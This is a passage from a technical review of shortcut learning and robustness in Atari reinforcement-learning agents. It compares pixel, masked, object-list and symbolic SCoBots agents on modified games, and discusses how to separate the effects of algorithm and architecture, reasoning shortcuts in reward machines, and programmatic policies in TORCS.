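IMPALA differs from the other algorithms in several ways. It is a policy-gradient method, but that can't fully explain its results, since PPO is one too and lost heavily in *Pong* and *FishingDerby*. IMPALA also learns from many copies of the game at the same time, which might help by giving the agent more varied experience, but PPO usually trains on several copies in parallel too. V-trace, a correction for slightly outdated policies, is specific to IMPALA, but it isn't obvious why it would change which cues an agent learns.

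The network is another possible explanation, because researchers often run IMPALA with a deeper network than DQN's. These scores can't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require comparing agents that differ only in algorithm or only in network.

### A partial replication with PPO

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues repeated the test for PPO on their rewritten versions of 15 games. Seven of these, including *Pong*, *Freeway* and *Kangaroo*, were also in the earlier comparison, and the other eight, such as *Enduro*, *Tennis* and *Phoenix*, were new. They trained new agents with three seeds for 10 million steps (40 million frames), at the low end of the usual range for Atari, and tested each agent for ten episodes on every modification.

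Performance fell for most combinations of game and modification and rarely improved. On several games, a simplification or a change in how objects looked was enough to make the pixel agents fail. Because JAXtari doesn't use the original games, these results make it unlikely that PPO's earlier failures were a side effect of editing the console's memory. They also extend the finding to more games, though largely the same research group carried out both studies.

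The replication is better evidence of general brittleness than of shortcut learning. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on all the modifications available for the 15 games, and many of these make a game harder or change what earns points. One hides the upper two thirds of the screen in *Beam Rider* behind fog, and another takes away 50 points for every shot in *Phoenix*. Any agent trained on the normal games would probably lose points under these changes. An average over all the modifications therefore can't show how often PPO fails when a game gets easier.

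Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute size of the performance change, and they interpret its staying well above zero as a sign that the drops are consistent collapses. But this measure counts gains as well as losses, and random variation between games pushes it above zero even when nothing has really changed. The signed change is better evidence, though it is still unreliable for games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO rarely finds any reward and so starts close to random play.

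The training setup may also have encouraged brittle policies. Delfosse and colleagues turned off sticky actions, a common setting that makes the game less predictable by sometimes repeating the agent's previous move. Each game still began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, which varies the starting point a little. With so little randomness, an agent can more easily succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Training the same agents with sticky actions would show how much the missing randomness contributes to brittleness. JAXtari is fast enough to make that experiment practical, and to repeat the comparison with IMPALA, which the replication left out.

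## How object-centric and symbolic agents fare

If an agent that plays *Boxing* from pixels stops winning when its own boxer turns red, it may have failed to locate its boxer. An agent that receives a correct list of objects can't fail this way, so if it still fails on changed games, the rule it learned is more likely to be the problem.

Early work on object representations in Atari aimed to raise scores on the ordinary games. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Davidson and Lake gave hand-made object representations to Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, and its performance on *Frostbite* rose substantially. The team that ran the human study later tested whether object representations also help when a game changes. It compared six kinds of object-centric agent with pixel agents on the same variations, all trained with PPO. The designs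 differ mainly in how much of the image they discard.

### Masks and channels

The mildest design changes only the picture. Blüml and colleagues call it OCCAM, for Object-Centric Attention via Masking. A detector draws a box around each object, and everything outside the boxes turns black. An ordinary convolutional network then learns from the last four masked frames. There are four versions:

- Object masks keep the grey pixels inside each box, so objects still look like themselves.
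- Binary masks paint every box white. The network sees where objects are and how big they are, but nothing else about them.
- Class masks paint each box in a shade that stands for the kind of object.
- Planes give each kind of object its own black-and-white picture. In Pong, the ball is alone in one picture and the opponent's paddle in another.

On the original games, agents with masks did about as well as pixel agents or better, even where the masks removed something that seems essential. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, the masks hide the maze walls, but agents with planes scored 7,188 and pixel agents scored 3,174.

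### Object lists

The next design replaces the image with a semantic vector, Blüml and colleagues' term for a list of numbers that gives the positions and other properties of the objects in the last two frames. A network without convolutional layers turns these numbers into an action.

The object lists come from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool built for Atari games. In these experiments it reads the objects from the console's memory, so the lists are nearly perfect. The agents therefore skip the difficult step of recognising objects from pixels, which matters for the results on recoloured games.

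### SCoBots and logical rules

SCoBots, the agents that exposed the Pong shortcut, go furthest. They turn a screen into an action in three stages, which Delfosse and colleagues write as s → Ω → Γ → a:

1. The extractor produces Ω, the list of objects. Each entry has a category, current and previous coordinates, width, height, colour and orientation.
2. A fixed set of functions computes Γ, the relations. They include the distance between two objects, the signed horizontal and vertical distances, and an object's speed. The designers choose these functions, and the agent doesn't learn them.
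3. A decision tree tests the relations one at a time until it arrives at an action.

Delfosse and colleagues use an algorithm called VIPER to distil the tree from a small neural network that takes the same relations as input. VIPER records what the network would do in many game states and fits a tree to those examples, giving more weight to states in which a wrong move would do more harm.

The trees depend on the relations more than the networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues left the relations out, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the networks did clearly worse only on *Seaquest*. A network can subtract one coordinate from another by itself, but a tree that compares single numbers with thresholds can only approximate the subtraction, using many branches.

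Another symbolic design, NUDGE, represents its policy as weighted logical rules, such as "jump if an enemy is close". A trained neural agent guides the search for useful rules, and further training adjusts their weights. NUDGE wasn't included in the comparison on changed Atari games, so it is unknown whether its rules would be more robust to these changes than the trees.

### How much each design loses

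The table below counts large and small losses on the 15 variations from the human study, calculated from the raw scores. A loss is the fall in an agent's advantage over random play. As before, the middle column leaves out the seven games that are doubtful tests for shortcuts.

| What the agent reads | Lost more than half, all games | Lost more than half, without the doubtful games | Lost less than 30% or gained, all games |
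|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Object masks | 9 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 15 |
| Binary masks | 7 of 15 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 15 |
| Class masks | 8 of 15 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 15 |
| Planes | 8 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 15 |
| Object list, plain network | 8 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 15 |
| Object list, SCoBots | 5 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 9 of 15 |

Every object-centric design does better than the pixel agents, and SCoBots do best. The interquartile mean of their 15 changes is a drop of about 20%, compared with a drop of more than 90% for the pixel agents.

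These counts need some care. In *Kangaroo*, the SCoBots and the plain networks scored zero on both versions, so their scores couldn't drop. In *Bowling*, several mask scores seem to be in the wrong column of the published table, which is another reason to prefer the middle column. Most of the mask scores also aren't new. They match those that Blüml and colleagues had already reported for OCCAM agents in games that randomly repeat actions, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

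### Changes of appearance

Most of the improvement comes from variations that change only how things look. Here are the raw scores on the original game and the variation:

| Variation | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list, plain network | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle coloured red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
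| RiverRaid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Amidar, player is a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 554 → 315 | 525 → 535 | 527 → 510 | 357 → 301 | 116 → 116 |
| Amidar, all enemies are pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 554 → 384 | 525 → 513 | 527 → 108 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |

Recolouring has almost no effect in the first three rows. Only the agents using object masks, which preserve each object's appearance, lose much performance, mainly in *Breakout*. They lose little in *RiverRaid*, where the masks include the recoloured objects but not the recoloured background, so the background was probably the larger problem for the pixel agents in that game.

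But this immunity is largely built in, because the extractor finds a red ball in memory as easily as a white one, and a binary mask shows either as the same white box. An agent whose detector reads the screen could fail as a pixel agent does, but at the detection stage. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect extraction by dropping 5% of detections and randomly shifting positions by about 3 pixels. The network version of SCoBots learned about as well as it did without the noise on every game except *Kangaroo*. However, the noise was random and present during training, so the test does not cover a systematic fault, such as a detector that never finds the red ball.

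The last row of the table is the exception, and it shows that agents can depend too heavily on the names of objects. When the enemies became pigs, the pixel agents did no worse, but agents with planes lost 80% of their score, and the SCoBots and plain networks lost even more. This is probably because the extractor gives pigs a different name from the usual enemies. The pigs would then appear in a plane that had always been empty in training, so the network would not have learned to use it. Agents that used binary masks, which don't include names, were barely affected.

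### Changes of gameplay

When the rules, the movements or the layout change, the advantage over pixels becomes patchy:

| Variation | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list, plain network | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
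| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 688 → 469 | 826 → 589 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 |
| BankHeist, two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 781 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
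| Boxing, boxers swap places | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |

The agents fail most clearly on *Frostbite*. When the floes stood still, people's scores rose more than fivefold, but no agent design scored above 70 points. The object lists give the exact position of every floe, so errors in perception can't explain the low scores. The plain networks and SCoBots were also by far the best of these agents on the original game, so it is hard to argue that they did poorly because they had learned little to begin with.

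In *Freeway*, the SCoBots did better than people, who averaged 35.8 crossings. The plain networks read object lists from the same tool but never crossed. The relations, the tree or the details of training could each explain the difference. The SCoBots' result could also be less impressive than it looks, because an agent that nearly always moves up would cross very quickly once the cars stopped, if none blocked its way.

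*Pong* needs a similar caution. The SCoBots kept their score against the frozen opponent, while the unguided SCoBots in the original study collapsed when they couldn't see the opponent. So the SCoBots in the later comparison were probably the guided kind, from whose inputs a person had removed the opponent. If so, they avoided the shortcut because the cue was gone, and a tree alone would not have saved them. (The published confidence interval for their score runs from 15 to −19, which must be a misprint.)

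The new *Ms. Pac-Man* mazes point to a limit of object lists. The lists don't include walls, so an agent can only memorize the maze. The SCoBots scored exactly 90 points in every game in each of three new mazes, which suggests that they got stuck in a similar way each time. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave representing mazes to future work.

The swapped boxers are the only case in the table where most object-centric designs do clearly worse than pixels. Binary masks show both boxers as white rectangles, so the network can tell them apart only by position, and after the swap it seems to have treated the opponent as the boxer it controls. This can't explain the plain network's result, because its input list keeps the two boxers in separate places. That network must have learned moves that suited one side of the ring.

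### Small losses from low starting scores

The SCoBots' 20% drop is measured from original scores that were often low. They scored lower than the pixel agents on 14 of the 15 original games, and less than half as much on eight of them. In *Breakout*, their score of 21 did not drop, but the pixel agents scored 391 on the original game. In *Amidar*, the pixel agents lost three quarters of their score with the paint roller, but still scored more than twice as much as the SCoBots did with or without it.

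The SCoBots look less impressive when their scores on the variations are compared directly with those of the pixel agents, because the two kinds of agent play the changed games about equally well. The SCoBots did better on seven of the 15 variations and worse on six, and both scored zero on the other two.

A policy may also be robust simply because it is weak. An agent that returns the ball in *Breakout* only a few times before losing it hasn't reached the situations where a better policy could learn to rely on the wrong cue. The large losses in *Frostbite*, *BankHeist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the SCoBots started from a decent score, fit this possible explanation, but the results in *Freeway* and *Pong* don't.

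The low starting scores are odd because Delfosse and colleagues found that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents on all nine games they tested, including *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. In that study, both kinds of agent trained for 20 million frames, and a person selected the SCoBots' inputs and added rewards in some games. The later comparison drew its agents from several sources, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

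### From masks to object channels

Blüml and colleagues found in their OCCAM experiments that masks protect an agent from changes in appearance but leave it vulnerable to changes in the game's logic. They also argued that masks reduce the Pong shortcut without any symbols, and so rejected the view, which they attribute to the SCoBots paper, that symbolic extraction is necessary. They are right on this narrow point, and even masks aren't necessary, since the C51 pixel agents in the same study coped well with the frozen opponent.

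Their explanation for the masks' success is less convincing. They suggest that a convolutional network first processes things that are close together, so without background it learns to track the ball, which bounces off the agent's paddle. But their pixel agents had convolutional layers too, and Pong has hardly any background to remove. The ranking of the masks also changed between tests. Against the frozen opponent, object masks averaged 20 points and planes 12 in the ordinary test, but 12 and 17 when the game randomly repeated actions.

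In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the same six researchers (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2026) concentrate on the planes, which they now call object channels. The channels substantially improve zero-shot robustness, and the agents remain competitive on the original games.

That agrees with the 2025 preprint, but the advice has changed. The preprint recommended stripping the input down to what matters, without settling on one kind of mask. The journal paper also finds that adding object channels to the ordinary pixels makes agents more robust and faster to learn than pixels alone. This supports giving the network better cues, with less emphasis on removing others. The journal paper's abstract mentions robustness to distribution shifts in general and doesn't repeat the preprint's warning about game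 logic. That warning still seems to apply, given how planes performed in *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

### Why naming objects does not end shortcuts

A list of objects removes some cues and makes others easier to use. Colours, textures and backgrounds disappear or have less influence, as do the shortcuts that depend on them. But the extractor doesn't filter the remaining objects by relevance. In Pong, it gives the opponent's position as exactly as the ball's, and SCoBots' relations include the vertical distance between the two paddles. A decision tree can then follow the opponent with a single test, just as it can follow the ball, so the shortcut is as simple as the right rule.

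A pixel agent, by contrast, has to learn to find each cue, and the two differ in size, movement and visibility. This may be why, in both studies, the plain network with an object list did even worse against the frozen opponent than the pixel agents trained with PPO. The list made both the misleading cue and the ball fully available, but the reward did little to make the network rely on the ball instead of the misleading cue.

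Leaving cues out can also create a shortcut. In *RiverRaid*, the player flies along a winding river and must avoid the banks, which the masks hide. Masked agents still scored about 8,000 on the original game, like the pixel agents. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents can learn the river's course by playing. When the researchers made the river straight and constant in width, the pixel agents' score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, but all four kinds of masked agent fell to less than 3,000. Pixel agents trained with DQN improved from 8,987 to 13,066, so the straight river isn't hard to fly. The masked agents never saw the banks, so they learned the river's usual course, which was only correlated with the cue they needed.

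Absolute positions cause trouble of another kind. Suppose a treasure is 5 pixels to the right of the player. In a list of screen coordinates, this simple situation looks different at every place on the screen, and the agent may learn the right response at some places and not at others. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the position of one object, the anchor, from all the others:

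Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor

They do the same with velocities. In Atari, the anchor is usually the player. If the whole scene shifts, every pᵢ changes by the same amount and every Δpᵢ stays the same, so the agent must act as it did before.

This tiny change had a large effect. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games with five seeds each, using both a plain network and a transformer, which can relate any object in a list to any other. The scores below are human-normalised, so 1 means human level.

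| Agent | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Pixel agent, for comparison | 0.69 | – |

On HackAtari variations, the transformer with relative positions lost 4% of its score, while the one with absolute positions lost 30%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 20% for SCoBots, because Derstroff and colleagues measure losses relative to the lowest possible score, while the SCoBots figure uses performance change, which is relative to random play. If the lowest score is 0 and random play earns 60, an agent that falls from 100 to 60 has lost 40% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

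Relative positions reduce, but don't eliminate, shortcuts that depend on screen position. Derstroff and colleagues note that fixed objects can serve as landmarks, and an agent that knows its distance from a landmark can work out where it is. Relative positions don't affect the Pong shortcut, because the ball and the opponent are still separated by the same small lag when measured from the agent's own paddle. Following one therefore remains almost as good as following the other.

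### Reasoning shortcuts

In the Pong example, the symbols are correct but the rule is wrong. A system that has to learn its symbols can also fail by applying correct rules to wrong symbols. Delfosse and colleagues mention neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic rules, among the models in which researchers have found shortcuts. In many of these systems, a network translates the input into symbols, and fixed rules derive an answer from them. When training evaluates only the answer, the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it attaches the symbols to the wrong things but the rules still produce the right answers.

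The problem also arises in reinforcement learning with neural reward machines. A reward machine is a diagram of a task, with a state for each stage and arrows that show which event leads to the next stage and when a reward is due. It takes the events as input. In a neural reward machine, the diagram is known, but a network must learn to recognise the events from raw observations. The network outputs a probability for each event, the machine turns these into a predicted reward, and training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards match those the agent receives. The agent also receives the machine's estimate of the current stage as input.

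In a hypothetical task, a robot earns a reward once it has visited both the kitchen and the workshop, in either order. A network that swaps the labels of the two rooms still predicts every reward correctly. More experience with this task cannot reveal the mistake, because the two rooms are interchangeable in the reward rule.

In general, let M be the function that turns a sequence of events into rewards, and let α be a way of mislabelling events. The mislabelling goes undetected if

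M(α(x₁), …, α(xₜ)) = M(x₁, …, xₜ)

for every sequence x₁, …, xₜ that occurs in training. With three kinds of place (kitchen, workshop and anywhere else), there are 27 ways to assign the three labels. For the task above, only two of them predict the reward correctly on every possible route, namely the right one and the swap. If the robot must visit the kitchen first and the workshop afterwards, the swap predicts a reward for the wrong order, and only the right labels survive.

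This holds only if the robot tries enough routes. Suppose that, in the ordered task, the robot enters the kitchen only through one corridor, and uses that corridor only to get to and from the kitchen. Then a network that labels the corridor "kitchen" and the kitchen "anywhere else" also predicts every reward. One trip through the corridor to the workshop, without entering the kitchen, would expose the error. So a reasoning shortcut can come from the rules or from the data, and more varied data help only with shortcuts that come from the data.

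A robot with swapped labels still earns its full reward on the original task, so the fault is hard to notice. But if someone reuses the symbols to send the robot to the workshop, it goes to the kitchen, and anyone who reads its record of events gets a false account of what it did. Symbolic policies are attractive largely because people can read and reuse them, and a reasoning shortcut undermines that advantage.

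The SCoBots in the Atari experiments avoided this problem because they got correctly named objects from the console's memory. Delfosse and colleagues also train the policy separately from object extraction, so the reward never affects the names. A system that had to learn its objects from reward alone would not be protected in this way.

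## Separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the architecture

In the comparison on changed Atari games, SCoBots lost the least performance, and IMPALA still played above human level on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude from these two results that changing an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than changing its algorithm does. But IMPALA is an algorithm that usually comes with its own network, so its success could support either side. Later in the paper, they attribute IMPALA's success to V-trace, distributed data collection and smoother policy updates, all of which concern the agent's training rather than its network.

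To find out which matters more, researchers have to change one thing about an agent and keep the rest the same. They need to control at least the following:

- Input. An agent that never receives the opponent's position can't learn to follow it, whichever algorithm trains it.
- Network. The type and size of the layers influence which cues an agent can easily extract.
- Policy form. A tree or a set of rules copied from a network may lose some of the network's behaviour, good or bad.
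- Training frames. A longer run gives an agent more time to exploit a cue, and also more chances to meet the rare cases where the cue misleads.
- Reward. A bonus for approaching the joey in *Kangaroo* can cure a failure that agents trained on the plain game score still show.
- Software. Programs that run Atari games can have different settings, for instance for how often they repeat an action.

Architecture includes the input, the network and the form of the policy, so even a fair comparison of two architectures may not show which of these caused a difference in results.

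### A two-way design

The usual way to separate two influences is a factorial design, which means training agents with every combination of the two. Let yᵢⱼ be the average performance change of agents with algorithm i and architecture j. It can be split into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all combinations. The main effect of the algorithm, aᵢ, is that algorithm's average minus μ, and the main effect of the architecture, bⱼ, is that architecture's average minus μ. The interaction, cᵢⱼ, is what remains of a combination's value after subtracting μ and both main effects.

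The following numbers are invented. They show performance change on a set of variations for two algorithms and two networks.

| | Small network | Large network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −80% | −60% | −70% |
| PPO | −70% | −10% | −40% |
| Average | −75% | −35% | −55% |

Switching from DQN to PPO improves the average by 30 percentage points, and switching from the small network to the large one improves it by 40. The two effects interact, since the large network adds 20 points for DQN but 60 for PPO. The network matters more on average, but with the large network, switching from DQN to PPO adds 50 points.

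Suppose someone has tested only DQN with the small network and PPO with the large one. Their scores differ by 70 points, but the data don't show how much of the difference is due to the algorithm and how much to the network. If DQN scored −80% with the large network and PPO scored −10% with the small one, the whole difference would be due to the algorithm. If those two scores were swapped, it would all be due to the network.

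Chance differences between training runs also make the two effects harder to separate. Suppose the scores of separately trained agents with the same algorithm and network have a standard deviation of 20 points. With n agents per combination, the standard error is 20/√n for the difference between the two algorithms or the two networks. It is 40/√n for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Three agents per combination, a common number in Atari studies, give standard errors of about 12 and 23 points, so the 40-point interaction in the example could well be due to chance. Twelve agents per combination would halve both standard errors.

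A convolutional network can't sensibly read a list of objects, and PPO can't adjust an ordinary decision tree by following a gradient. Researchers therefore can't test every algorithm with every architecture, but they can make smaller comparisons, such as testing two algorithms with each of two networks that read pixels.

Whether the algorithm or the architecture appears to matter more also depends on which options researchers compare. Four of the six algorithms that Blüml and colleagues tested are DQN and its close relatives, while the architectures range from convolutional networks to decision trees. It would be unsurprising if results varied more across the architectures, and that would not show that architecture matters more in general.

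### Auditing the 2025 comparison

IMPALA differed from the value-based agents in algorithm, network and evaluation software. Blüml and colleagues tested it on a separate computer with envpool, a different program for running Atari games, because the downloaded agents required that program. The network alone could have a large effect. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) write in *Impoola* that the network usually used with IMPALA has 15 layers and clearly outperforms older convolutional networks. DQN's standard network has only three convolutional layers.

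The paper is also inconsistent about PPO's network. According to the main text, every pixel agent except IMPALA used the standard DQN network. According to the appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style network. This changes the interpretation of two results:

- When the *Pong* opponent froze, PPO collapsed but IMPALA did not. If the two had similar networks, the network is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If PPO had DQN's network, it remains a possible one.
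- When the shields in *Space Invaders* moved, PPO and IMPALA held up better than the value-based agents. If PPO had DQN's network, this points towards the algorithm. If it had an IMPALA-style network, the network could explain the advantage of both.

The agents also differed in their training. Blüml and colleagues trained the pixel-based PPO agents themselves for 200 million frames, but the agents with masks trained for only 40 million. The hyperparameter table lists 200 million timesteps for PPO, which would be 800 million frames if a timestep is one action lasting four frames. The DQN, C51, Munchausen DQN, i-DQN and IMPALA agents came pretrained from other people's collections, and the SCoBots came from their developers. In the paper that introduced them, SCoBots trained for 20 million frames.

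The number of separately trained agents is also unclear. One passage describes three trained agents per algorithm, but another describes three evaluation seeds, which could mean testing the same agent three times. In that case, the confidence intervals would not reflect differences between training runs, which the earlier results for C51 in *Pong* suggest can be large.

The table shows what these problems do to the main comparisons.

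| Comparison | What differs | Can it isolate a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, C51 and Munchausen DQN | Algorithm | Largely, since all three come from one collection and use the standard network |
| The four kinds of mask | Input | Largely |
| Pixel PPO and masks | Input, training frames, possibly network | No |
| IMPALA and the value-based agents | Algorithm, network, evaluation software | No |
| SCoBots and pixel PPO | Input, network, policy form, probably training frames, possibly reward | No |

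DQN, C51 and Munchausen DQN are related algorithms, and all lost heavily on most games, so switching among these three does little for robustness on average. The four kinds of mask differed more in their effects on individual games than in their overall number of large losses. Neither comparison shows how the effect of changing the algorithm compares with that of changing the architecture.

The paper's main finding, that pixel agents fail on many simplified games, doesn't depend on separating the algorithm's effect from the architecture's. The paper compares each agent's score on a variation with the same agent's score on the original game, so the network and training history are the same in both. However, its explanation of why some agents fail less than others is doubtful.

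Training PPO and IMPALA with both networks, for the same number of frames and in the same software, would show whether IMPALA's robustness comes from its algorithm or its network. The experiment would need more than three agents for each combination of algorithm and network. Beylier and colleagues used ten agents per algorithm, a suitable number, when they compared A2C (a simpler relative of PPO), PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a descendant of DQN) on Atari games. They tested the agents on recoloured versions of *Breakout* after every million training steps. Repeated testing also lets researchers compare algorithms after equal training or at equal skill, so that they don't mistake slow learning for robustness.

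### Changing one part of the architecture at a time

Researchers have isolated the effect of the architecture more carefully than that of the algorithm, mostly by training every agent with PPO. In the OCCAM experiments by Blüml and colleagues, for example, the pixel agents and masked agents all trained for 40 million frames. Most of the masks produce an image of the same size as the ordinary one, so the same convolutional network can read it, although planes need extra input channels. The masked agents' advantage against the frozen *Pong* opponent in these experiments is therefore much better evidence for an effect of the input than the later comparison between agents trained for 40 million and 200 million frames.

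However, the effect of the input varies between tests. Masks helped against the frozen opponent but hurt when the river in *RiverRaid* became straight. An average over many games would hide this difference, just as an average over algorithms hides how a network's effect depends on the algorithm. The comparison with the object-list agent is also less controlled because that agent needed a different type of network.

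In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues tried to reduce this remaining difference by training pairs of PPO agents, one on pixels and one on object lists, with the same learning rate, number of steps and other settings. The pixel agent has three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units. The object agent has two fully connected layers, the first with 461 units, chosen to match the number of parameters in the convolutional layers, and the second with 512.

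The match between the two networks is only approximate. The pixel agent's convolutional layers have about 78,000 parameters. The object agent's 461-unit layer has that many when the object list contains about 170 numbers, but the length of the list varies between games. The 512-unit layer is also much larger in the pixel agent, with about 1.6 million parameters in the usual layout compared with 237,000 in the object agent. Still, both agents in a pair have the same algorithm, reward and training length, so if one is more robust, the cause must lie in the input or the network.

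Derstroff and colleagues come closest to a full two-way design, because they tested a plain network and a transformer, each with absolute and with relative positions. The table shows their agents' scores on *Alien*, in which the player clears eggs from a maze while avoiding aliens.

| Version of *Alien* | Relative, transformer | Relative, plain | Absolute, transformer | Absolute, plain | Pixels |
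|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,511 | 1,658 | 474 | 748 | 1,644 |
| Scene shifted at random | 1,686 | 1,613 | 242 | 584 | 277 |
| Object list shuffled | 1,639 | 310 | 494 | 228 | – |
| One egg left | 1,584 | 1,741 | 100 | 60 | 1,908 |

Whether relative positions or a transformer makes an agent more robust depends on what the test changes. With relative positions, both the transformers and the plain networks cope with a shifted scene and with a single remaining egg, but with absolute positions, both lose most of their score when only one egg is left. When the object list is shuffled, the transformers keep their scores with either kind of position, while the plain networks' scores collapse because these networks rely on each object being in its usual place.

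The scores vary by several hundred points, so small differences in the table mean little. The pixel agents lost five sixths of their score when the scene shifted but did better than usual with one egg left, so an agent that is robust to one change can still be fragile to another.

The SCoBots experiment in which Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects has the same two-way design, with the type of policy (tree or network) and the presence of relations as its factors. Removing relations hurt trees on far more games than it hurt networks, so the two factors interact. The researchers would have concluded that relations were nearly useless if they had tested only networks, and essential if they had tested only trees.

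Since each tree learns by imitating a network, most of the damage must occur during imitation. The experiment measured scores on the original games, so it shows what each kind of policy can learn, not whether it relies on shortcuts. It still shows that giving the agent relations and using a tree aren't independent choices.

### Giving symbolic agents the same pixels

Most of these object-centric agents receive almost perfect object data from the console's memory, an advantage that no choice of network or training time can remove. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, call comparisons with pixel agents unfair for this reason. They built a version of SCoBots that takes screen images as input instead.

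Their agent finds objects with a neural network called SPACE, which learns to rebuild the picture from a background and a set of objects. MOC, an added training method, uses motion to improve the detections. The agent then classifies the objects, tracks them from frame to frame and computes relations between them. PPO trains a small network on these relations. Finally, ECLAIRE uses 50,000 examples of the network's decisions to turn it into if-then rules.

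Grandien and colleagues compared agents that used learned object detection with agents given perfect object data, and agents that used networks with agents that used rules. They also gave the agents either all relations or only those that people had judged relevant. The table shows average scores for networks with two hidden layers.

| Source of objects | Policy | Pong, all relations | Pong, selected relations | Boxing, all relations | Boxing, selected relations |
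|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console memory | Network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Console memory | Rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Learned from pixels | Network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Learned from pixels | Rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

For comparison, ordinary pixel agents scored 16.4 on *Pong* and 90.3 on *Boxing*.

The costs differ between the games. With all relations, replacing the network with rules cost 18.5 points on average in *Pong*, and replacing perfect objects with learned ones cost 6.5. In *Boxing*, the rules cost only 7.5 points on average, but learned objects cost almost 34. So a symbolic agent's handicap can come mainly from its policy form in one game and mainly from its perception in another. (*Boxing* points aren't comparable with *Pong* points, but the ratio within each game is.)

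Selecting relations by hand made the rules far more successful in *Pong* but lowered every score in *Boxing*, perhaps because people left out something the agents needed. Detection accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well the agents played. The detector did best on *Boxing*, yet learned objects lowered scores the most in that game. On a third game, *Skiing*, the detector labelled many trees as the player, and Grandien and colleagues didn't train agents on that game.

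The comparison is fairer than one that gives the symbolic agents perfect information about objects, but these agents still had help. People told the system which parts of the screen could contain moving objects, how many kinds of object to expect and, in some versions, which relations to use. However, the symbolic agents trained for 10 million frames, half as many as the pixel agents. Each score comes from a single training run tested in five games, so small differences may be due to chance.

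Grandien and colleagues didn't test changed games, which leaves open whether object-centric agents are still robust to new colours when they have to find the objects themselves.

### Programs and neural networks on equal terms

Outside Atari, several studies found that programs generalise better than neural networks to conditions not seen in training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four of these studies and found that the networks often differed from the programs in more than policy form. They changed the networks' inputs or rewards in a driving simulator and a grid world, and tried a new neural baseline in a parking task.

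Most of these tests make the task larger or harder than it was in training, so a network can fail them without having learned a shortcut, as with harder Atari games. But if a network passes, being a network didn't make its failure in the earlier study inevitable.

**TORCS.** In this racing simulator, an earlier study had compared networks with programs that read a few sensors and switch between simple controllers. The networks drove faster on the training tracks but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalised because they drove more slowly, which helps on tracks with sharper turns. To test this, they made the network more cautious through its reward:

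reward = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the others penalise drifting sideways and leaving the centre. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

Every term is proportional to speed, so driving faster raises the reward only when β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car on the centre line, this holds up to an angle of 45 degrees with the original reward but only 27 degrees with the cautious one. Beyond these angles, slowing down reduces the penalty.

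The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. The networks learned with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48, 10 of 13 agents |
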